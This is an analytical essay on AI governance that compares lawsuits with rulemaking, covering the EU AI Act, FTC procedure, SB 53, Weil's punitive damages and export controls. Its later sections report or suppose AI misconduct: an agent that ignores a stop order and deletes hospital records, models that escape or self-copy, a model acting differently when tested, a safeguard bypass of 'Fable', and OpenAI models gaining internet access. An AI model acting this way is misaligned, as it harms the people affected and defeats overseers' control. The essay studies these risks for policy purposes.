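The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost partly for lack of proof, and claimants against AI companies often have this problem. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how a claimant must show why inspecting a model is necessary before being allowed to do so, but may be unable to show this without inspecting it. The company can also refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, users' privacy or cost. The paper calls this the "privatization of proof", because the party that controls the evidence can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

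Cen and colleagues draw much of their detail from criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that DNA came from a particular person. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to let a defendant's lawyers see the source code, partly because published descriptions and validation studies seemed sufficient. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett*, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over this code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

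An earlier case about a different DNA program, FST, helped the defence in *Pickett*. A court had ordered the release of FST's code, and an audit found that the program left out certain data. Its documentation didn't mention this omission, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The FST disclosure gave the court in *Pickett* a concrete reason to order disclosure too.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and claimants may lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They point out that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. An expert who can't examine a model's parameters might learn enough by sending it many queries and studying users' logs, which would let the company keep its most valuable secrets. They propose a three-part test for judges that draws on existing ideas of relevance, proportionality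 and necessity. The test uses the legal claim as a baseline for how much access is justified.

People who sue over harm from a chatbot have an advantage in that they may already have the conversations. Parents may find them on a child's phone, and Garcia could quote her son's in her complaint. Someone harmed by another user has no such record, which is why the woman who feared her former boyfriend needed a court order. Even a transcript won't show what the company's tests found before release, or whether its managers ignored a warning. The company may also have altered or withdrawn the model by the time an expert asks to test it.

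Better access to evidence would not necessarily lead to more precedents. Cen and colleagues report that when court-ordered disclosure exposed clear flaws, the companies often settled. The evidence most likely to win a case can therefore lead to a settlement before any ruling, and if the settlement is confidential, the next claimant may not be able to see that evidence.

### Changes without a judgment

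Supporters of these suits can reply that a complaint may improve a product or a law long before any judge rules. Some evidence supports this. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks harmful content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It introduced parental controls the next month. In October 2025, while *Garcia* was still open, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

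It is harder to show that the lawsuits caused these changes. Journalists were reporting on the same deaths, and the FTC had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban. The timing of OpenAI's post suggests a connection with *Raine*, but the company could have prepared it earlier. Companies can also reverse voluntary changes, as Replika's developer did with erotic role-play.

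The link between these lawsuits and legislatures is easier to document. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee about her son that September and cited papers from her lawsuit against Character Technologies, including the company's motion to dismiss. The senators could therefore read the company's arguments as well as her account of them. The next month, California adopted a companion chatbot law that she had publicly supported. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks.

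The California law applies to every company that offers such a chatbot in the state, including those that no family has sued. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for damages, so a future claimant can rely on the duties it sets out without having to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product.

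## AI rulemaking compared on speed, cost and durability

California's companion chatbot law specifies in advance what an operator should do when a user talks about suicide. Without it, families and companies would argue over that question in one lawsuit after another. Whether such a law is worth writing depends a good deal on how many of those lawsuits there would be. Kaplow (1992) set out the economics of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards*.

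Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers decided in advance what was too fast, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Most AI test cases involve standards, such as reasonable care, unfair practices and fair use.

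In a simplified version of his comparison, a rule costs F to write. Each dispute costs c_s to decide under a standard and c_r under the rule, which is normally less because the hard thinking has already been done. If n disputes arise before the rule goes out of date, the rule is cheaper when

F < n(c_s − c_r).

Suppose a rule on chatbot warnings costs $10 million to write and saves $50,000 per dispute. It pays for itself after 200 disputes, which takes two and a half years at 80 disputes a year.

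Technical change can shorten the rule's useful life. Suppose that each year, changes in products put half of the remaining disputes outside the rule. The rule would cover 80 disputes in its first year, 40 in its second and 20 in its third, and the total would never exceed 160, so it would never recover its cost. If the share were 40%, it would break even. But change also brings new users, and if the number of disputes doubled to 160 a year, a rule that stayed up to date would pay for itself in 15 months.

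A test case is an attempt to get the benefit of a rule for the cost of one dispute. If a lawsuit that reaches an appeals court costs $3 million and produces a ruling as clear as a rule, it is much cheaper than a $10 million rulemaking. But many lawsuits end without such a ruling. If only one in four produces one, and the others cost as much, the expected cost of a ruling is $12 million. *Garcia* and *Bartz* both settled before an appeals court ruled, so a low rate seems realistic for private suits against AI companies.

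The formula counts the cost of deciding disputes but not the harm people suffer while they wait for a rule or a ruling. It also assumes that the rule is right. A mistaken rule misleads every company it covers, although a company can at least read it and object. The formula also doesn't show who pays or who takes part. Taxpayers usually pay for a rule, while the parties pay most of the cost of a lawsuit. A campaign group choosing between them will consider its own budget.

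### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT was released 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. They then added duties for general-purpose AI models. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages from February 2025 to August 2027.

The largest group of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into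 force, amending the AI Act*.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent, and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
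| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Officially, the delay happened because the technical standards meant to help companies comply and the national authorities meant to enforce the law were not ready on time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In Kaplow's terms, the EU had adopted its rule before completing the work included in F.

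The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the EU has already postponed one set. A company that spent money in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 may wonder whether to do the same for December 2027. The delay weakened advance notice, which is supposed to be one of the main advantages of a general rule.

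The delay will have some lasting effects, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A supplier could therefore put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting those duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply. The FTC's deletion orders, by contrast, applied to models that companies had already built.

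The amendment also corrected what legislators saw as a mistake in the Act's definition of a "safety component", which risked treating some harmless software as high-risk. The new text excludes functions that only assist users or improve performance. The legislature made this change for every company at once, about two years after adopting the rule. Solow-Niederman doubted that courts would revise their early AI decisions so readily.

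But the companies with most to gain from a revision are often the best organised. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes heavy pressure from industry, and particularly from Germany, to spare machinery makers from following two sets of rules. That pressure largely succeeded, and the safety requirements for AI in machinery will now come mainly through the law on machinery. The result may be sensible, since overlapping rules can be expensive without making anyone safer, but it shows that a public process doesn't give everyone equal influence.

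The same amendment shows that the EU can act fairly quickly. The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. It covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that can foreseeably be made to produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

Someone will have to decide which measures are reasonable and adequate, so even this rule contains a standard. The European Union lists possible measures, such as filtering outputs and training a model to refuse, but says they must suit the particular system. The first enforcement cases will probably determine much of what "reasonable and adequate" means.

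Some of those cases may end without a ruling. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now has sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If such a company offers commitments during an investigation, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. This resembles an FTC consent order, except that a detailed statute underlies it. The AI Office must publish the decision and name the company, so competitors will learn more than they do from most of the Irish regulator's confidential advice.

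### Why the FTC rarely writes rules

The FTC's reliance on cases makes more sense given the procedure it must follow to write rules about unfair or deceptive practices. In 1975 and 1980, Congress added many steps to the usual notice-and-comment process.

*It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers 2015) lists the steps the FTC must follow to make a rule. The FTC must first publish an advance notice and send it to committees in both houses of Congress. It then publishes the proposed rule, with an analysis of its likely costs and benefits and of the alternatives. Anyone can demand a hearing before an independent officer, and people affected by the rule may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. The FTC's staff and the hearing officer each write a report, and the public gets at least 60 days to comment on both. The final rule needs another economic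 analysis and a statement of how common the practice it regulates is. A court then reviews the rule more strictly than it would most agencies' rules.

Lubbers measured the time from the published proposal to the final rule. Seven rules made under these procedures took 5.57 years on average, compared with 2.94 years for ten older rules. Six attempts that never produced a rule lasted 8.66 years on average. For one rule on consumer credit, the staff compiled a record of about 500,000 pages.

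The FTC has made rules much faster when Congress has let it use the ordinary procedure. Lubbers's examples took between 64 and 375 days. The children's privacy rule took 190 days, and a revision of the telemarketing rules took 364 days even though the FTC received 64,000 comments. The comparison somewhat overstates the ordinary procedure's advantage, because Congress had already decided that a rule was needed and often much of its content. Still, it suggests that the extra steps cause a good part of the delay, and that public participation need not take five years.

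The extra steps also give opponents more to challenge. In October 2024, five years after publishing its first notice, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required businesses to make a subscription as easy to cancel as to start. Industry groups and businesses challenged the rule in four federal appeals courts, according to Manatt's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC’s Recently Amended Negative Option Rule*, and the Eighth Circuit heard the combined case.

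The FTC had skipped the preliminary economic analysis required for any rule that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, because it estimated that its click-to-cancel rule would have a smaller effect. Morgan Lewis' *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated Ahead of Planned July 14 Effective Date* (2025) reports that the administrative judge who ran the FTC's own hearings had found that the effect would reach that threshold. On 8 July 2025 the court struck down the whole rule. Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025) reports that the court called the procedural errors "fatal" but did not endorse the business practices at issue.

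The Eighth Circuit vacated the FTC's click-to-cancel rule six days before the agency planned to start enforcing it in full. MS Law Group's *FTC’s Negative Option Rule (Click to Cancel) Vacated by Eighth Circuit* notes that the earlier version remained in force. That version dates from 1973 and covers only one kind of subscription plan.

The FTC has had more success with a rule on fake reviews, the problem it also tried to address through its case against Rytr. It gave advance notice of the rule in November 2022 and adopted it unanimously in August 2024. The rule bans businesses from creating, selling or buying fake reviews, including those written with AI. The FTC brought its complaint against Rytr a month after adopting the rule. By the end of 2025 it had set aside the Rytr order, but the rule remained in force and the agency was sending warning letters based on it.

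This is partly because the rule targets people who deceive consumers, whereas the order restricted a tool that some of them might use. Procedure also matters. The FTC needed little more than Rytr's consent to cancel the order, but to make a substantive change to a rule, it normally has to repeat the long procedure used to write it. The nine amendments that Lubbers studied took 5.26 years on average. The slow procedure therefore also protects these rules from the next majority, if they survive in court.

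### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, much faster than the EU passed the AI Act. California's governor vetoed a bill in September 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a less demanding one, SB 53, the following January. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

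SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these partly as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

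New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like California's law, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

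These laws passed quickly partly because they cover few companies and leave the most difficult decisions to them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its approach to catastrophic risk, but does not specify how safe a model must be or which tests it must pass. That keeps F low, but a future court may still have to decide whether a developer took enough care. Still, as Phillips recognised, a standard for reports would be hard to produce through a lawsuit.

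Lawsuits have continued alongside the laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

### Test cases against the rules

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list the laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states responsible. It also called for a proposal to Congress to create a single national framework.

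Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, but a president can't repeal one by executive order. Congress had passed no general AI statute, so state laws had little federal law to conflict with. The administration therefore needed test cases, and the task force's job was to bring them.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued first, on 29 December, challenging a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

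In April xAI also sued over a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the executive order had criticised by name. The Justice Department joined the case in support of xAI. Colorado had passed the law in May 2024 and had already postponed it once, to June 2026. In May 2026, before the court had decided whether the law was constitutional, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Legislators had wanted to change the law before anyone sued, so the lawsuit was not the only cause. But the result resembled a settlement, in that the challengers got much of what they wanted and other states got no ruling on what they may do.

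Congress could make many of these cases unnecessary. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A state can pass a law in months, but Congress could override it just as quickly.

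### Rules and cases side by side

Comparisons of speed depend on the starting point chosen. SB 53's first duties took effect less than a year after the bill was introduced, but the process took nearly two years if the vetoed bill counts as its first draft. The table counts rules from their first formal proposal or notice. It counts cases from when the lawsuit was filed or, for regulators' orders, from the event or announcement named. The final answer for a rule is the adopted text, and for a case it is a ruling that can no longer be appealed.

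| Rule or case | Time to a first duty | Time to a final answer | Who is covered | How it was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 2 months, then amended after 2 more years | Providers and deployers across the EU | Legislators postponed the high-risk duties |
| FTC click-to-cancel rule | Never enforced in full | 5 years to adoption | Subscription sellers across the US | A court struck it down over a missed step |
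| FTC fake-review rule | 23 months | 21 months | Businesses across the US | No known reversal |
| SB 53 | Just under a year | 9 months | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | No known reversal, but Congress could override it |
| RAISE Act | 22 months, if it starts on time | 9 months to signature, then amended | Large frontier developers | Legislators changed it before it applied |
| Italy's action over ChatGPT | 10 days after the data leak | No ruling on training | OpenAI | A court annulled the later fine over jurisdiction |
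| FTC order against Rytr | Under 3 months after the proposed settlement | No court ruling | Rytr | A later Commission set it aside after about a year |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Trial ruling after 10 months | No appeals court ruling | The parties and members of the settlement class | Not reversed, but a settlement prevented an appeal |
| British insurance test case | First judgment after 3 months | 7 months | Eight insurers, with guidance for the rest | Not reversed |

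## Whether norms from early incidents carry over to advanced AI

The policyholders in the British insurance case had already lost their income, and the insurers had the money to pay them. If a highly capable AI system escaped human control, or helped someone kill thousands of people, a court might find that nobody could pay for the damage, and its judgment would come too late for the victims. Duties worked out in disputes over refunds, photographs and chatbots may therefore not help much against these risks.

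### The argument and its premises

The doubt can be written as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Early cases involve an identified victim, a completed harm, a traceable cause and a defendant able to pay.
2. The gravest advanced-AI risks lack some of these features.
3. A norm extends reliably only to cases that share the features it was built on.
4. Norms from early cases therefore won't extend reliably to the gravest risks.

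The description of early cases fits private lawsuits fairly well, and American federal courts require part of it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for this error because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the company had not shared the error outside its own files. By the same reasoning, people whom an AI system puts at risk but does not otherwise harm may have no claim for damages in federal court.

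Regulators can usually act without proving that anyone was harmed. Italy's Garante fined Replika's developer without having to prove that the chatbot had injured a particular user, and Britain's ICO pursued Snap over a risk assessment. Early claimants also can't count on the defendant being able to pay, since Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy.

The risks also differ considerably from one another. An attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design would have identifiable victims, and investigators might find the attacker's conversations with the model. But the attacker would have caused the deaths more directly than the developer, and no company could afford to compensate for them. If a system copied itself to other computers against its developer's wishes, investigators might struggle to establish whose model it was. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to bring a case or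 decide it.

The third premise is too strong. In 1852 New York's highest court let a couple sue a drug maker they had no contract with, because it had sold a poison in a jar labelled as a mild medicine. In 1916 the same court extended the drug maker's duty to the maker of a car with a defective wheel, because a badly made car also endangers lives. The two products had little in common, but the reason for the duty applied to both. A judge who looks for that reason does more than the lower courts in Dutz and colleagues' model, which copy the nearest precedent. Still, the extension took 64 years, and AI developers release new models every few months.

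A norm from an early AI case should extend to a new case if the reason for it still applies there. Some of these norms meet that condition, but others depend on an injury or on unlawful data.

### Which norms depend on an injury

| Norm | Early cases | What a breach involves | Use against advanced-AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth about a system | Everalbum, Workado, Replika | A false or missing statement | Good, and it may cover published safety promises |
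| Assess and test before release | Snap, Rite Aid | Missing or poor tests | Good, if it also covers use inside the company |
| Keep records of data and tests | The FTC's deletion orders, indirectly | Often no separate breach, but poor records make other duties costlier | Good |
| Take responsibility for what one's system does | *Moffatt* | A careless statement or act that causes a loss | Good as a principle, weak as a source of compensation |
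| Compensate people the system injures | *Garcia*, *Raine* | Injury and a provable cause | Weak |
| Delete models built on unlawful data | Everalbum, Edmodo, Alipay | Unlawful collection or use of data | Weak |

A company can breach a duty to disclose or test without hurting anyone, so a regulator can enforce the duty while a catastrophe is still preventable. Good records would help investigators trace the cause of an accident, which may otherwise be hard to do in the gravest cases.

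Deletion orders are a poor fit for dangerous models because a developer could train one entirely on lawful text. Deleting the developer's copy also doesn't help if someone has stolen the model or the developer has published it. Lee's alternative, which treats deletion as a kind of product recall, makes more sense here, but the FTC has not built a line of cases on it.

Even the duties that carry over have to be worked out again for advanced AI. Snap had to consider what a chatbot would do with teenagers' data. A developer checking whether its model would deceive it has to design quite different tests, and the model may behave differently if it classifies the situation as a test. A court could require both companies to "assess the risks before launch", but the first case would not show how to do the second assessment.

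### Thalidomide and the Exxon Valdez

Legislators can write a rule that goes well beyond the incident that prompted it. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug.

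Kelsey reviewed thalidomide under the 1938 drug-safety law, which Congress passed after a toxic solvent in a liquid medicine killed people who drank it. Thalidomide was nothing like the solvent, but the norm carried over because the law required proof of safety for new drugs in general instead of banning the solvent.

In October 1962, three months after a newspaper told Kelsey's story, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that new drugs work. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so the facts of the disaster gave no reason for this requirement. It came from a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and the bill got enough votes to pass because of the tragedy. The economist Sam Peltzman later argued that the requirement greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably more effective, though other researchers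 disputed this.

The response to an AI incident may likewise depend on which proposals have already been drafted. Members of Congress have introduced two bills on advanced AI, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them early attempts to address the problem.

The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* accident included a safeguard too narrow to prevent a later, larger spill. In March 1989 the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 gradually barred single-hull tankers from American waters, so that a ship could scrape a rock without losing its cargo. In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Double hulls could not prevent this spill because the oil came from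 the seabed. Eleven workers died, and the well released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*.

Congress could have foreseen this in 1990. Another well in the same gulf, Ixtoc I, had leaked oil for more than nine months in 1979 and 1980, but in Mexican waters. Congress gave more weight to the tanker accident, which was more recent and had happened in Alaska, much as Schauer's account of vivid cases would predict.

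The act's more general provisions did apply in 2010. It made whoever was responsible for a spill pay to clean it up, whether the oil came from a ship or a well. It limited an offshore operator's liability for other damages to $75 million, a tiny part of the eventual cost, but BP agreed to waive the limit. Operators also needed a response plan. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals at risk, although none live there. The duty to write a plan had carried over from tankers to wells, but nobody had made sure the plan was any good. The same could happen with the safety frameworks that California requires of AI developers.

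### Damages for a narrow escape

A small incident can serve as a test case for a catastrophe if the same failure could cause both. Suppose an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and deletes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital has a claim, the harm has already happened, and the company can pay damages. A court can also ask why the agent didn't stop, and the answer is relevant to agents used elsewhere, including those that could do far more harm.

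Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would have courts use such incidents to make developers pay for larger risks. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan (2024), he discussed how tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, could do this. It is difficult, Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. An essay in the magazine Noema gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be.

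Weil's solution is to add punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the claimant lost, when a related but smaller harm reaches court. In a simplified version, let q be the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, and p the chance of a smaller incident that a court could compensate. The company should expect to pay qL in all. If it pays only when the smaller incident happens, the punitive award, P, has to be

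P = qL / p.

Suppose a new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss, L, is $10 trillion and the expected loss is $100 million. The company and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion, so on average they would pay only $200,000 in ordinary damages for the catastrophe. There is also a 1 in 50 chance of a smaller incident with $10 million in damages, which adds another $200,000 in expected damages.

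Suppose a safety programme costing $30 million would halve both risks. It would reduce the expected loss of life by $50 million but save the company only about $200,000, so a company that considered only its own liability would skip it. Under the formula, the smaller incident would bring a punitive award of $5 billion. The company would then expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages without the programme and $50 million with it, so the programme would be worth buying.

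Weil combines this with other reforms. He says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law falls short because claimants must prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. He would apply strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. By February 2026, his framework also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) advertisement for a talk on it.

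One objection is that a company might prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, a $10 million filter might halve the chance of the smaller incident without affecting the chance of the catastrophe. If the court still awarded $5 billion, the filter would save the company $50 million. If the court knew about the filter, it could double the award to $10 billion, which would eliminate the saving. But a company that cut the chance of the smaller incident to 1 in 1,000 would face an award of $100 billion and could pay only a fifth of it.

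Weil accepts that liability could encourage companies to eliminate "warning shots" without much reducing catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. An incident that a filter could have prevented would then bring little or no punitive award. This removes the reward for installing the filter, but it also means that nobody pays for the catastrophic risk until a more closely related incident occurs.

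The formula also requires a value for q, and informed people disagree enormously about it. If a jury thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, the award would fall from $5 billion to $500 million. The parties would have to argue about the probability of something that has never happened, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

American constitutional law may be a larger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the example is 500 times the compensation. In 2008, the Court set an even stricter limit in the *Exxon Valdez* litigation, though only for maritime cases. It reduced a jury's $5 billion punitive award against Exxon to $507.5 million, about the same as the compensation.

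A claimant could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm considered in *TXO* was harm to the claimant, and that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages mainly concern potential harm to people outside the case. Courts would have to change these rules, or legislators would have to find another way to charge for the risk.

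Weil writes that most of the objections he hears come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or think his proposals are politically unrealistic, but he has also debated people who take the risk seriously. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. This is a good argument for making developers pay, but they could also pay through compulsory insurance or a fee before release, neither of which requires waiting for the right kind of accident.

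A narrow escape may also harm nobody at all, in which case there is usually no claimant to receive punitive damages.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government acted against an AI company over a harm that might happen. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

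The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find. As Rozenshtein describes the two accounts, neither includes a victim.

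The department could act this quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. The department doesn't have to consult the public first or publish the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

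It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A foreign user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to software as outside the export rules.

The government might reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. When a company in the United States gives a foreigner a compiled program, the rules don't treat this as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility isn't enough to create an export, distillation probably isn't either. Rozenshtein was more willing to see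 a plausible basis for the order, such as the idea that particular dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology.

Four days before the order, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop any licensing system without plausible statutory backing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Legion dropped its suit once access returned. One of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), but the suit ended before a judge ruled on that question.

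The letters bound only Anthropic, but OpenAI soon acted as if it were similarly bound. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to the public as it had planned. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for more than two weeks.

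An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing such models and said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to Adam Conner's analysis for the Center for American Progress. Conner wrote about the framework again in October for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), he asks, among other things, which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

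Conner calls the result "de facto" licensing, which seems fair for OpenAI and Anthropic, since they had reason to think they needed permission for their strongest models. But in an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what they have to show. A smaller developer could not tell from the order how serious a weakness has to be before the government acts. Six months earlier, the FTC had made this harder to guess by setting aside the Rytr order, partly because potential misuse was not enough for liability.

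The case therefore answers one part of the transfer argument, because it shows that a government can act on an advanced-AI risk through a single case without waiting for an injury. However, the government did so here by avoiding the public explanation and judicial review that make a case useful to other companies.

The episode could have been turned into a rule in several ways. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical criteria in a temporary category of its export list, so that every developer would know what concerned the department. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* proposes keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. Anthropic said it would give the government early access to its models and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google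 on a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses. It hoped this would become the basis for "systematic rules for the whole industry" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### OpenAI's pause and the British test

Developers also make rules for themselves after an incident. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). It was the company's second such pause. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had improved its security after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but that the improvements were not enough.

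This is a small test of the transfer argument within one company. OpenAI knew its own systems, had a recent failure to learn from and wanted to prevent another, yet the lessons of the first incident did not prevent the second. A court or regulator would have had less information and would probably have done no better.

OpenAI's next set of rules, published on 28 September, was broader. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI wants these documents to develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, but admits that AI models are harder to analyse with the same rigour.

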